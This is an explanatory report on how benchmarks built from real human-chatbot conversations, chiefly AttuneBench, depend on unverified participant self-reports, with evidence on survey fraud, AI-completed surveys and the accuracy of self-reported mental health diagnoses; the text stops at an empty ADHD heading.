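# Self-reported participant data as a limit on the validity of benchmarks built from real human-model conversations

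## What does a benchmark of real conversations take on its participants' word?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key, which researchers use to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can get the answers for arithmetic or computer code by working the sum or running the program, but emotional conversation has no equivalent method. If someone tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister and the chatbot replies with advice, the quality of the reply depends on what that person felt and whether they wanted advice. Some benchmark developers therefore record a real conversation, ask the person to label it, and score other models on how well they predict the labels.

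The participant is the person who holds the conversation and labels it. Most of what participants supply is self-report, meaning anything they state about themselves that the researchers record without outside confirmation. Examples include an age ticked on a form, a diagnosis, an opinion about religion and a statement that the last reply was irritating.

There is good reason to rely on such statements. Emotional intelligence is hard to measure, according to Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench*, because "Only the participant in a conversation knows what they felt". The usual substitutes are outside annotators, other language models acting as judges, and invented scenarios with ready-made answers, and all rely on guesses about something the participant could be asked directly. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who marked a chatbot down for poor empathy and explained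 that it should have offered videos. The participant had never asked for videos, so nobody reading the transcript could have known they were wanted.

An answer key built from participants' self-reports is only as reliable as those reports. AttuneBench, a benchmark of emotional intelligence that the companies Pareto and Thoughtful released in May 2026, is a useful running example because its developers acknowledge this weakness and publish enough detail to trace where each self-report is used.

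### How AttuneBench collects its labels

Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) recruited participants for *AttuneBench* through an application form that asked for country, education, line of work, gender, age range, command of English, mental health diagnoses and willingness to discuss sensitive topics. From a larger pool they accepted eleven adults, all native English speakers living in the United States. Six reported no diagnosis and five reported one or more. The eleven then completed a longer profile, which included short standard questionnaires on personality, well-being and symptoms, and questions about their attitudes to language models and recent upheavals in their lives. In it, they also rated how they felt about each of 50 conversation topics. Participants earned $20 an hour, plus $50 for every ten accepted conversations.

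Each session opened with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a list of 20 feeling words such as "inspired", "irritable" and "ashamed". Participants rated how strongly each word applied to them at that moment, from 1 to 7. The software then picked a topic at random, without repeating one for the same person, and participants could get another if they found it distressing. It also connected them to one of eight language models, called the original model, without revealing which one. The split among models was very uneven, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was the original model in 119 of the 200 conversations.

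Each conversation had to run for at least five exchanges. Most stopped near that minimum, with a median of six and a maximum of eleven. While talking, participants could attach one or more mood-shift tags to any turn, each a PANAS word with an intensity from 1 to 7.

Participants then did the labelling in the same sitting, so that their reactions were still fresh. They filled in the PANAS again and reported what they had mostly wanted from the model (for example, to vent or to think through a decision), how clear their emotions had been, and how well the replies had fitted their needs. They also rated the original model on four abilities that psychologists distinguish within emotional intelligence: perceiving emotion, using it in thought, understanding it and managing it.

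They then went back through the conversation and, at every turn, revised their mood-shift tags and answered at least ten yes-or-no questions from a set of 36, such as whether the reply had asked a follow-up question or made a moral judgement. GPT-4o mini suggested which questions applied, and participants could change the selection. They answered each question twice, once for what the model had done and once for what they would have preferred. The original model received those preferences and wrote a second reply. Participants then wrote their own ideal reply, drawing on both of the model's replies without copying them, and compared the three in pairs. The procedure yielded more than 50,000 annotations, by Pareto's count.

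Those annotations come from very few people, who each contributed between 2 and 50 conversations. Three of them account for 128 of the 200 conversations. One person's reporting habits can therefore affect a quarter of the data.

### Scoring a model against the labels

An evaluated model is tested after the conversation has ended and never talks to the participant. It reads the recorded conversation one turn at a time, without seeing ahead, and predicts what the participant tagged, how they answered the yes-or-no questions and which replies they preferred. At the end it predicts the second PANAS and the answers about the conversation as a whole. The scoring program compares each prediction with the participant's own label, which it treats as the correct answer, or ground truth. If a participant tagged the third turn "nervous", a model that predicts "excited" is marked wrong, whatever the transcript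 looks like to anyone else.

Lubrano and colleagues tested eleven models from seven companies. The main turn-level measures, with the lowest and highest score among the eleven, were these:

| Measure | What the model has to predict | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion F1 | The exact mood-shift tags | 0.106–0.141 |
| Emotion VA | The same tags, with credit for near misses | 0.227–0.278 |
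| Observed-behaviour accuracy | The participant's answers on what the original model did | 0.832–0.862 |
| Preferred-behaviour accuracy | The participant's answers on what they wanted it to do | 0.767–0.827 |
| Pairwise accuracy | Which of two replies the participant preferred (chance is 0.5) | 0.450–0.646 |

F1 combines the share of predicted tags that were right with the share of reported tags that the model found. If a participant tags a turn "nervous" and "upset" and a model predicts "nervous" and "afraid", both shares are one half, so F1 is 0.5. Emotion VA (for valence and arousal) also gives "afraid" some credit, because it scores a predicted word by how close it is to the reported one. It uses a published lexicon of human word ratings to place all 20 words on a plane according to how pleasant and how aroused each feeling is. The greatest distance between any two of the words sets the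 scale.

A composite score from 0 to 100 then sums up the test:

Composite = 100 × (0.24E + 0.49V + 0.27H)

E is the average of the two emotion measures. V is the average of observed-behaviour, preferred-behaviour and pairwise accuracy. H covers the second PANAS, the ratings of the four abilities and the questions about the whole conversation. Every term measures agreement with something a participant wrote down. The composite excludes a separate score, in which another language model grades the evaluated model's own draft replies.

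Observed-behaviour accuracy is the only ingredient of the composite that an outside reader could check against the transcript. That reader could verify many of the labels, such as whether a reply contained a follow-up question, but not all of them, since the same set of questions asks whether the tone was "appropriate for the moment". Observed-behaviour accuracy makes up a third of V, or about 16 per cent of the composite's weight. The remaining 84 per cent or so depends on participants' feelings, wishes and opinions.

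The models' scores were close, ranging from 54.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 50.1 for Grok 4. The emotion term contributes less to these totals than one might expect from the benchmark's name. It supplies fewer than five of Opus 4.6's 54.3 points, while V supplies almost 37.

### Three jobs for a self-report

AttuneBench most obviously uses self-reports as the answers against which it scores models, so an error in a self-report changes what counts as correct. If someone felt ashamed but tagged "irritable" because it was easier to admit, the scoring would favor a model that takes the message at face value over one that correctly recognizes the shame.

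Self-reports are also used to sort people into groups. Lubrano and colleagues compare 107 conversations from the six participants who reported no diagnosis with 93 from the five who reported at least one, and find that all eleven models track the second group's emotions less accurately. The models don't have to predict the diagnosis, which is used only to group the conversations. Each group contains few people, and one wrong answer on an application form would move all of that person's conversations to the other group. Gender was also used for grouping in a small pilot, in which three outside annotators tried to predict participants' labels in seven conversations. With two annotators, a shared gender seemed to help a great deal (a correlation of 0.78). Adding the third lowered the correlation to 0.40, which was not statistically significant.

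Finally, in a setting called Omniscient mode, the evaluated model receives the participant's self-reported psychological profile and first PANAS before it starts predicting. A false report can lead the model to a wrong prediction where it would otherwise have been right. On the 25 conversations tested this way, the extra information did not raise the composite score for most models. The experiment cannot show whether the profiles were inaccurate, whether they were accurate but of little use for predicting a given turn, or whether the models made poor use of them.

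The same questionnaire, the PANAS, can be used in all three ways. In Omniscient mode, the model is given the participant's PANAS answers from before the conversation. The answers from afterwards are among those to be predicted. The change between the two is used to group conversations by whether positive or negative feeling rose by at least five points. A participant who marks every feeling as mild out of habit would affect all three uses.

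### Reliability and validity

A participant's label is reliable to the degree that they would give the same label again under the same conditions. AttuneBench contains one small, accidental test of this. An annotator in the pilot turned out to be the original participant in one of the seven conversations, and so had to predict labels they had given weeks earlier. They matched about 80 per cent of their own yes-or-no preferences and 60 per cent of their choices between replies, where guessing would match about half. They gave the same answer as before on how clear their emotions had been, but a different one on how well the replies had fitted their needs. The test involved only one person and one conversation, and conditions had changed in the weeks between, but Lubrano and colleagues reasonably conclude that their ground truth includes some noise from within the individual.

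Validity is the degree to which a measurement supports the interpretation someone places on it. The participants in the study by Suh and colleagues rated themselves as highly empathetic, at 4.37 out of 5 on average. They averaged 41.0 on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, an established measure, while its developers' first sample averaged 46.25. So the group looks highly empathetic by one measure and less so by the other. Both measures might give consistent results when repeated and still support different conclusions. The questionnaire can't settle which conclusion is right, because it also relies on what participants report about themselves.

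Validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, so the same AttuneBench score can support one claim well and another poorly. In the paper, Lubrano and colleagues write that high scores "indicate accurate prediction of participant preferences in 200 sampled conversations". This claim is modest, and what participants say they prefer is close to being the preference itself. In the announcement, Pareto restates the finding on diagnoses more strongly, writing that "models misread emotions most for users navigating mental health conditions". That claim holds only if the tags match what people felt, and if the people who reported conditions have them and the others don't.

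### What the developers concede, and whether it is structural

In an appendix on self-reported data, Lubrano and colleagues list demographics, diagnostic categories, attitudes to conversation topics and PANAS ratings, none of which they verified independently. They had told participants to discuss their actual experiences and avoid role play, but they accept that nobody can fully verify any single conversation. They learned from informal participant feedback that some conversations drew on real experiences but presented past events as if they were happening now. Participants may also have held things back or changed their answers out of discomfort. The list omits participants' preferences, which are equally self-reported and carry more weight in the composite than the emotion tags.

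To address these problems, they screened applicants for willingness to discuss sensitive subjects, let participants change topic or withdraw at any time, and reviewed the finished conversations to remove personal information. The first two safeguards plausibly make candour easier and the third protects privacy, but none of them tests whether a statement is true. They also encouraged participants to omit or modify identifying details as they talked, which is sensible but means that some of the transcripts depart from the facts by design.

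The appendix then describes reliance on self-report as "a structural limitation of any benchmark grounded in genuine human-model interaction". Structural here means that the weakness comes with the method, so that more care or money would not remove it. Yet the next sentence explains that checking the self-reports against independent psychometric instruments (standard questionnaires, tests or interviews whose reliability and validity researchers have studied) was outside the scope of the first release. A check that a team postpones for reasons of scope is a check that could be made. The word fits some of the self-reports much better than others, as sorting them by what could confirm them shows:

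| Self-report | What could confirm it | Main use in AttuneBench |
|---|---|---|
| Age range, education, country of residence | An outside record, such as an identity document or certificate | Selection; description of the participants |
| Mental health diagnosis | An outside record, from the clinician who made it | Dividing participants into groups |
| Symptoms, personality, well-being | Partial indicators, such as a clinical interview or the view of someone close | Information for the model |
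| Attitudes to topics and to language models | Partial indicators, such as past behaviour or the same answer months later | Description of the participants |
| Feelings at a turn, mood before and after | No record | The answer key; mood groups |
| Preferred behaviour and preferred reply | No record | The answer key |

For the top two rows, the limitation is practical. Documents exist, and a research team could ask to see them, though this would cost money, make recruitment harder and reduce participants' privacy. Only the team that collects the data can check, and only while it knows who the participants are. The public dataset omits names, contact details, exact ages and any location more precise than a country, so anyone who downloads it cannot trace a participant's records.

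Some entries don't fit neatly into one category. A document may show a person's legal sex, but their own answer determines how they identify. A medical record can confirm that a clinician made a diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence that someone who reports no condition has none. Claims in the middle rows can be checked against evidence but not proven. For example, a clinical interview can make a report of severe anxiety more or less believable, but it still consists largely of asking the person.

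The term "structural" fits the bottom two rows because no document records, for example, a passing feeling of shame in the fourth exchange. If the researchers replaced the participant's tag with an outsider's judgement, they would be using the substitute that AttuneBench was meant to avoid.

The self-reports that could be checked are mostly used to sort participants into groups, while those that cannot be checked mostly form the answer key. If a second version of AttuneBench inspected every participant's papers and medical records, its comparison between diagnosed and undiagnosed participants would be more reliable, but the models' composite scores would be no less uncertain.

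### What other datasets take on trust

AttuneBench is small, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is far larger and also relies on self-reports. In late 2023, its team recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants reported their age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and country, described their values in their own words, and rated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy. Then they talked to the models and scored the replies on a sliding scale. PRISM is a source of human feedback rather than a fixed test, but its purpose is to link opinions about models to the kind of person who holds them, so it depends heavily on the self-reports that divide people into groups.

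Kirk and colleagues note in a footnote that some participants came from countries where the team had run no dedicated study. They give outdated or incorrect Prolific details as one possible reason, and they kept these participants in the sample. They also found only weak correlations between the qualities that participants called important in the survey and the qualities they credited when judging actual replies. The team suggests that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain this. Participants may still have answered truthfully, because what people say they value in general may differ from how they react to a particular reply. In that case, a benchmark's designers have to choose which of the two to treat as the preference.

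SENSE-7 is closer to AttuneBench in design. Suh and colleagues invited a random sample of employees at a large technology company, and 109 of them completed the study, with 695 conversations over about four weeks. Participants chose their own tasks and worked with one of four chatbots without knowing which. They reported their mood on a ten-word version of the PANAS before and after. They also rated each reply for empathy, overall and on seven dimensions, or marked empathy as irrelevant, as they did for more than half of the 6,997 replies. Recruiting through an employer confirmed only where the participants worked. Their gender, age, traits, moods and empathy ratings were all self-reported. When the team had GPT-4o predict a conversation's average empathy rating on a five-step scale, it was correct 48.7 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for always guessing the most common step.

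In *EmoHarbor*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026) screened participants more strictly. They selected 50 of the more than 600 people who filled in their questionnaire, based on the completeness and quality of the answers. Applicants needed experience with language models, a clearly defined personal problem to discuss and a stable psychological condition. Each of the 50 talked to five models and rated them. The team then interviewed participants and excluded those who had not taken the task seriously, which left 183 dialogues out of a possible 250. Such interviews can reveal carelessness, but they are less likely to identify a sincere participant who misjudges their own state or a careful one who leaves something out.

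Unlike AttuneBench, EmoHarbor uses self-reports to build simulated users. For its Chinese-language test, the team took participants' descriptions of themselves and their problems, removed identifying details, and used language models to help expand them into profiles with habits, a manner of speaking and a script of likely reactions. The simulated users talk to the model under test and grade it. Each one includes any mistakes in the participant's description, along with whatever the expansion added. Ye and colleagues checked the simulated users' grades against the participants' own ratings, which are also self-reports, and report correlations of mostly around 0.4 to 0.5.

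A benchmark can leave out participants altogether by simulating the conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, does this and has a language model judge whether the model under test showed specific helpful or harmful behaviours, such as supporting a user's own learning. Human experts reviewed a portion of the verdicts, and a majority of them agreed with the automated judge in 83.3 per cent of those cases. The experts needed only the transcript, because they were judging the model's behaviour and there was no real user whose feelings they could misread.

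## How often do paid participants misstate who they are?

Researchers who checked basic facts about paid participants, such as age, gender or military service, have found that anywhere from almost none to more than four in five misstated them. Much of the difference depends on whether a particular answer would earn the participant money.

### Reasons for a wrong answer

If a study admits only women, or only people over 50, someone who doesn't qualify can earn the fee by saying they do. Other people give a false age or location to protect their privacy. Many false answers are accidental. People rush, tick the wrong box, or forget to update their profile after moving abroad.

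Sometimes no option on a form fits the participant. AttuneBench's application form listed high school, GED (an American equivalent of a high school diploma), several degrees, professional certification and "Other" as education options. Someone who left university after three years could reasonably choose "High school" or "Other", so two people with the same history could be recorded in different categories without either lying.

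To estimate how many people misstate who they are to get paid, researchers can ask them the same question twice, once when nothing depends on the answer and once when payment does. Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017) did this in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, using Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They built a panel of 1,108 American workers, who answered general surveys with no hint of which answers might later be useful. They then invited the panel to paid studies open only to people with a certain characteristic, and counted people as impostors if their new answer contradicted their old one. In most cases they also ran the study without the entry requirement, to see how many people changed their answers anyway.

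| Entry requirement | Panel members who met it at first | Paid participants who changed their answer to qualify | Participants who changed it when nothing depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | Not tested |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | Not tested |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |
| Is 50 or older | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Was raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Is female | 49% | 25% | 0% |

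Carelessness accounts for very few of these misstatements. When there was no entry requirement, none of 144 people changed their age bracket between the two times they were asked, and none of 154 changed their gender. But this comparison only detects inconsistent answers, so it would miss workers who gave the same false age both times, for example to protect their privacy.

The impostors also answered other questions differently. Men posing as women liked a pink phone case more than the real women did. Among the supposed over-50s, whose average age was 33, 8 per cent turned down every fibre supplement on offer, compared with 25 per cent of genuine over-50s. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues suggest that some impostors answer as they imagine the other group would. In a benchmark, this could affect the labels as well as the participant's profile.

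A randomised experiment also found false claims, without needing to identify who lied. Langkammer, writing for the Penn Memory Center, says researchers offered people payments such as $5 or $10 for a survey. Some groups had to meet a requirement about flu vaccination to qualify, while a control group was paid regardless of vaccination status. Random assignment should make the groups alike, so the researchers could estimate false claims by how much more often the other groups gave qualifying answers than the control group did. That excess ranged from 10.5 to 22.8 per cent. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* reports that even small payments led people to lie.

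### Why small groups fill up with false members

Even a low rate of lying can badly contaminate a sample. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a study and 20 of them (2 per cent) belong to the group the researchers want. If 2 per cent of the other 980 falsely claim to belong, that adds about 20 more, so about half of the people selected don't belong to the group.

More generally, let *p* be the share of applicants who belong to the group and *f* the share of the others who falsely claim to. If all the true members identify themselves, the false share of those who claim membership is

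(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

At the same rate of false claims, 2 per cent of non-members, about 2 per cent of the people who say they belong to a group would not belong to it if the group made up half of the applicants, and about 15 per cent would not if it made up a tenth.

This arithmetic helps explain the MTurk results above. If workers under and over 50 had been equally likely to respond to the invitation, lies from only about 11 per cent of the younger ones would have been enough to make 43 per cent of the participants impostors. Chandler and Paolacci (2017) warn of the same effect in *Lie for a Dime*, which reports four studies on MTurk. Workers misstated their demographics and possessions when they were told a study's requirements or could infer them from an earlier rejection or from similar studies.

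Bell and Gift (2022) report an extreme case in *Fraud in Online Surveys*. They hired a market research firm to survey current and former members of the US Army. About 7 per cent of Americans are serving or have served in the military. Of the people who claimed Army experience, 43.3 per cent failed a question about saluting, which recruits learn in basic training. Another 35.5 per cent passed it but described careers that law or military rules make impossible, and 3 per cent gave highly improbable accounts. In total, Bell and Gift judged 81.8 per cent of responses invalid.

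Some of those who failed the saluting question may have been real soldiers who didn't read it properly, so the figure doesn't measure lying alone. Bell and Gift also found at least 73 suspicious repetitions in the answers, which suggests that some people applied repeatedly. The share of people without military experience who made a false claim is therefore probably lower than the roughly one third it would be if each person had applied only once.

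### Bogus respondents in opt-in polls

Many online polls rely on opt-in sources, where people sign up through advertisements or email lists and collect rewards. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six sources. It estimated that about 4 to 7 per cent of respondents in the opt-in sources were bogus, meaning they made no real effort to answer truthfully.

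Later figures are higher, though they depend heavily on the test. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed answers from 11,114 American adults surveyed in November 2024. The survey included four questions about things almost nobody could have done, such as visiting the International Space Station or using a social media platform that the researchers had made up. Eighteen per cent said yes to at least one. A fraud-detection company's automated check flagged nearly half of the same sample.

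The false answers cluster in certain groups. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, 24 per cent of those who described themselves as Hispanic said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, against 2 per cent of everyone else. Among adults under 30 the figure was 12 per cent. Mercer explains that insincere respondents tend to claim these identities, so the figures don't show that Hispanic or young people answer carelessly. Insincere respondents probably make these claims because researchers are keen to find such people, which helps them get into more surveys.

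Checking identities made Mercer's data slightly worse. The survey asked people for their name and address so that the team could look for them in a national database of voters. About half refused, and they looked more honest than those who agreed. Only 3 per cent of the refusers answered yes to ten or more of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics, compared with 12 per cent of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that produced a match, possibly with somebody else's record. Removing everyone without a match mostly removed genuine people who valued their privacy or weren't registered to vote. *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review by the research organisation NORC, also warns that overly strict exclusion can distort findings.

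### Answers written by AI

Since 2025, researchers have also worried that some participants are computer programs. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built and tested a program that completes surveys on its own. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human, according to the abstract reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). The recruitment company Prolific acknowledges that the program could impersonate people of a given demographic group and pass the usual quality checks.

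That showed what such a program can do, but not how many are in use. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the debate has mixed up people who ask a chatbot for help, people who give a program a survey link to complete, and programs that maintain their own accounts on a recruitment platform. They think programs with their own accounts are much harder to sustain, because companies such as Prolific track each member's behaviour and devices over time. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

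The available estimates disagree. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific employee on that team, also led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. On MTurk, 11 to 16 per cent appeared to be automated, but no other platform exceeded 1 per cent. Most flagged responses looked like they came from crude, older bots. Differences in quality among human respondents mattered several times more than automation did, and companies that run their own panels provided the best data.

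Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, which had made no mistakes on 125 AI-completed and 124 human surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't released the tool. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, which probably made its samples cleaner than average.

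*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher failure rates, from 6 to 41 per cent, using different tests on seven platforms. Only 2.4 per cent of people tested in person failed, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the higher rates. Differences in platforms and tests may explain some of the disagreement. Detection also remains difficult. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because of patterns in response times. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept another researcher's demonstration that those patterns were not enough to prove that bots had taken part.

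The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation that traced bot-like answers to people abroad who knew little English. The investigation also found Facebook posts offering MTurk accounts for sale. A platform that checks people's identity when they join may not notice when someone else takes over an account.

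Platforms have added further checks. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, lists identity verification, more than 50 checks before a member can take part, and monitoring for automated behaviour since February 2026. The company has also offered a check for AI-written answers since May 2025. These descriptions come from Prolific itself. Even if the checks work as described, they establish that a real person is answering, but that person can still give the wrong age.

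### What carries over to AttuneBench

Percentages from anonymous polls of thousands don't apply directly to AttuneBench's eleven participants, and high rates of bogus, duplicate or fully automated participants are unlikely in this group. Lubrano and colleagues gave participants a project lead to contact and expected each conversation and its labelling to take 30 to 90 minutes. They also thank members of the "Pareto annotation team" for taking part, which suggests a continuing working relationship. Participants had to write an ideal reply at every turn, which would be hard for someone who clicks through surveys at random, and the researchers read every conversation, if only to remove personal details.

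Applicants to this study also had a financial incentive to give answers on the form that would help them get in. At $20 an hour plus $50 for every ten accepted conversations, ten conversations would earn someone between $150 and $350. The most active participant contributed 50, worth between $750 and $1,750 on the same terms. A place in the study was worth far more than one in the flu vaccination survey, where small payments led people to lie.

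People applying to discuss their emotions with a chatbot could easily guess some of the answers the team wanted, such as "Yes" when asked if they were willing to discuss sensitive topics. The diagnosis question was harder to exploit because the team accepted people with and without one, though their answers may still have been inaccurate. Selecting for diversity in gender, age and education also favors less common profiles, so the rare-group problem applies here too. If 5 per cent of applicants were aged 55 to 64 and 2 per cent of the rest claimed to be, more than a quarter of the applicants in that age band would be false. These rates are illustrative, because the make-up of AttuneBench's applicant pool is not public.

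Months of contact wouldn't necessarily expose a false answer, because a participant's real age or education might never come up. Live conversation is an imperfect safeguard too. Pellicano and colleagues found impostors posing as autistic adults or parents in three online studies that used video calls, according to the summary in Behaviorist Book Club's *A possible threat to data integrity for online qualitative autism research*. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend recording people's characteristics before they know which answers lead to paid work. If the AttuneBench team had asked its participants again after accepting them, it could have caught accidental errors, but anyone who had lied to get in would have had reason to repeat the lie.

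Even a low error rate matters with only eleven participants. If each had a 4 per cent chance of misstating a particular fact, the highest rate on MTurk when nothing was at stake, the chance that at least one had done so would be about 36 per cent.

The bonus may also have influenced how much people contributed. Eight participants supplied at least ten conversations, and seven of them stopped at or just past a multiple of ten: 10, 10, 11, 12, 20, 41 and 50. This could be a coincidence, and it doesn't suggest that anyone lied. But participants may have started some conversations to reach the next $50 rather than because they had something to discuss.

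Participants getting help from another chatbot is a more realistic concern than fully automated participants. Gordon and colleagues found signs of language model use mainly on difficult or open-ended questions, and AttuneBench asked participants for original writing at every turn. If a participant had another chatbot draft the ideal reply but honestly preferred that reply, the preference label would still be sound. But if a chatbot wrote the participant's own messages, the evaluated models would be inferring a person's feelings from words that person didn't write.

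## How accurate is a self-reported mental health diagnosis?

Outside checks support nearly all self-reports of a clinician's autism diagnosis and about three in four self-reports of a depression diagnosis. The evidence is weaker for anxiety and ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). Many people who report no diagnosis have a condition that no clinician has identified. Both inaccurate reports and unidentified conditions affect AttuneBench's comparison of participants with and without a reported diagnosis.

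### What a ticked box can mean

The diagnosis question on AttuneBench's application form let applicants choose conditions such as ADHD, anxiety, depression, autism, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, or answer "None", "Decline" or "Other". The version that Lubrano and colleagues published has no follow-up question about who made the diagnosis or when.

The form would group together everyone who ticks "Depression", whatever the basis for their answer. A psychiatrist may have diagnosed one applicant last month. Another may have received a diagnosis from a family doctor ten years ago and been well since. Others may have scored highly on a screener, a short questionnaire that flags a probable condition but does not diagnose it. Some may recognise themselves in descriptions of depression without having taken a test or seen a clinician.

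An answer of "None" is ambiguous too. It could come from someone who has had symptoms for years but never seen a doctor about them, or from someone who has a diagnosis but doesn't want to tell a company that is deciding whether to accept them. Applicants could honestly keep a diagnosis private by choosing "Decline", but Lubrano and colleagues don't report whether any of the eleven participants did.

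These distinctions can change who is in a group. For a study of ADHD and premenstrual symptoms, *Increased risk of provisional premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD)*, Broughton, Lambert and colleagues (2025) surveyed 715 British residents aged 18 to 34 who were assigned female at birth. They recruited through Prolific, whose standard profile asks members whether they "consider" themselves to have ADHD. About half the sample had said yes. Of that half, only 27.8 per cent said a clinician had diagnosed them, and 49.4 per cent reported enough symptoms and impairment to pass a threshold on an ADHD questionnaire.

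Of the people who considered themselves to have ADHD, 151 (more than two in five) had no diagnosis and did not pass the symptom threshold. The team left them out of its comparisons because their status was unclear. Among people who did not consider themselves to have ADHD, 14.2 per cent passed the threshold. All of these answers are self-reports, so the study can't establish who has ADHD. It does show that a researcher who asked only the Prolific question would get a group in which most people had no diagnosis.

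### Depression and anxiety

Researchers usually check a reported diagnosis of depression with a structured clinical interview. The interviewer asks a fixed set of questions about symptoms and compares the answers with diagnostic criteria, usually those in the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM.

*Validity of a self-reported diagnosis of depression* (Sanchez-Villegas, Schlatter and colleagues, 2008) compared self-reports with clinical assessments for 104 people from a long-running study of Spanish university graduates. Of these, 62 had reported that a doctor had diagnosed them with depression and 42 had not. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists assessed them without knowing what they had reported, and confirmed 46 of the 62 diagnoses (74 per cent). The team defined depression broadly. Fewer than half of the confirmed cases were major depressive episodes, and 30 per cent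 were adjustment disorders, which are reactions to stressful events.

The assessors also found that 8 of the 42 people who had reported no diagnosis were not free of depression. That is a smaller share, but it applies to many more people. In the population the team sampled from, 935 people had reported a diagnosis and 6,329 had not. At the rates found in the interviews, about 694 of the first group and 1,203 of the second would have had depression. The question would therefore have identified

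694 / (694 + 1,203) = 0.37

or 37 per cent of the people with depression, while correctly leaving out 96 per cent of the people without it. The 37 per cent depends heavily on those eight people, and only about a quarter of those invited took part, so the true figure could be quite different.

A much larger German study found errors in the same two directions. *Respondents’ report of a clinician-diagnosed depression in health surveys* (Maske, Hapke and colleagues, 2017) draws on a national survey in which 4,483 adults had a diagnostic interview, typically about six weeks after answering questions about their health. Of the 249 who reported a diagnosis of depression that had been present in the past year, 73.4 per cent met the criteria for at least one mental disorder, but only 51.8 per cent met them for depression or another mood disorder. Two thirds of the people who met the criteria for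 major depression had not reported a diagnosis.

The results varied with age. Among 18- to 29-year-olds who reported a diagnosis, 62.6 per cent met the criteria for major depression, compared with 29.8 per cent of those aged 65 to 79. Maske and colleagues suggest that doctors may mistake older patients' physical complaints for depression, and that older people may forget symptoms or find the interview's questions hard to follow. If the doctor was wrong, the participant accurately reported a mistaken diagnosis. Only 22.7 per cent of young adults with major depression reported a diagnosis, and this seems to be largely because they saw doctors less often. The difference in reporting between them and middle-aged people was no longer significant once the team accounted for sex and the number of visits.

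Reports of anxiety look less specific. *Indicators of mental disorders in UK Biobank* uses a questionnaire in which 157,363 members of a large British health study reported their diagnoses and symptoms. Of the people who reported a diagnosis of depression, 62 per cent described symptoms that met the study's criteria for it. Of those who reported a diagnosis of anxiety, only 26 per cent met the criteria for anxiety, while 53 per cent met the criteria for depression. Because participants reported both the diagnoses and the symptoms, this comparison can show whether their answers are consistent but not which of them are true.

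Medical records provide a source other than the participant, but they also have gaps. *Using large biobanks for psychiatric genomic research* (Keyes, Gimbrone and colleagues, 2026) compared self-reports of depression with health records for 131,392 people in *All of Us*, an American research programme. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.30, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the wider samples, 26.2 per cent of people reported depression, while 11.3 per cent had it in their health records.

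The records could miss real cases of depression, so they don't show that more than half of the reports were false. Keyes and colleagues counted depression in the records only if the relevant codes appeared on two dates between 30 and 180 days apart, so a single appointment didn't qualify. Many records were also incomplete. In South Carolina, they showed depression in 0.2 per cent of people, almost certainly because mental health visits were missing.

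### Autism

Self-reports of autism have proved far more accurate. SPARK is an American registry of autistic people and their families, who state when they join that they have a professional diagnosis. The registry does not routinely verify this, but *Neuroticism Drives Associations Between Repetitive Behaviors and Depression in Autistic Adults* reports that when researchers later checked participants' medical records at one clinical site, they confirmed 99 per cent of the diagnoses. *Improving the measurement of alexithymia in autistic adults* reports that an older registry, now part of SPARK, asked members for proof, and 98 per cent could produce valid clinical documents.

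These figures come from favourable conditions. SPARK recruits mostly through university autism clinics, where people have usually had a thorough assessment. The 254 people in the record check were 10.7 years old on average, so parents or caregivers must have supplied most of the reports. A paid study that recruits adults online has neither advantage, and under those conditions impostors can pose as autistic people, as Pellicano and colleagues found.

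A diagnosis in a medical record also doesn't prove that the person has the condition. Coleman, Lutsky and colleagues (2015), in *Validation of Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnoses in Large Healthcare Systems*, had experts review the charts of young people whose American health records contained an autism diagnosis. The experts classified 845 charts and judged that 81 per cent showed confirmed, probable or possible autism. The diagnosis was more likely to be right if the chart recorded it at least twice.

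### ADHD

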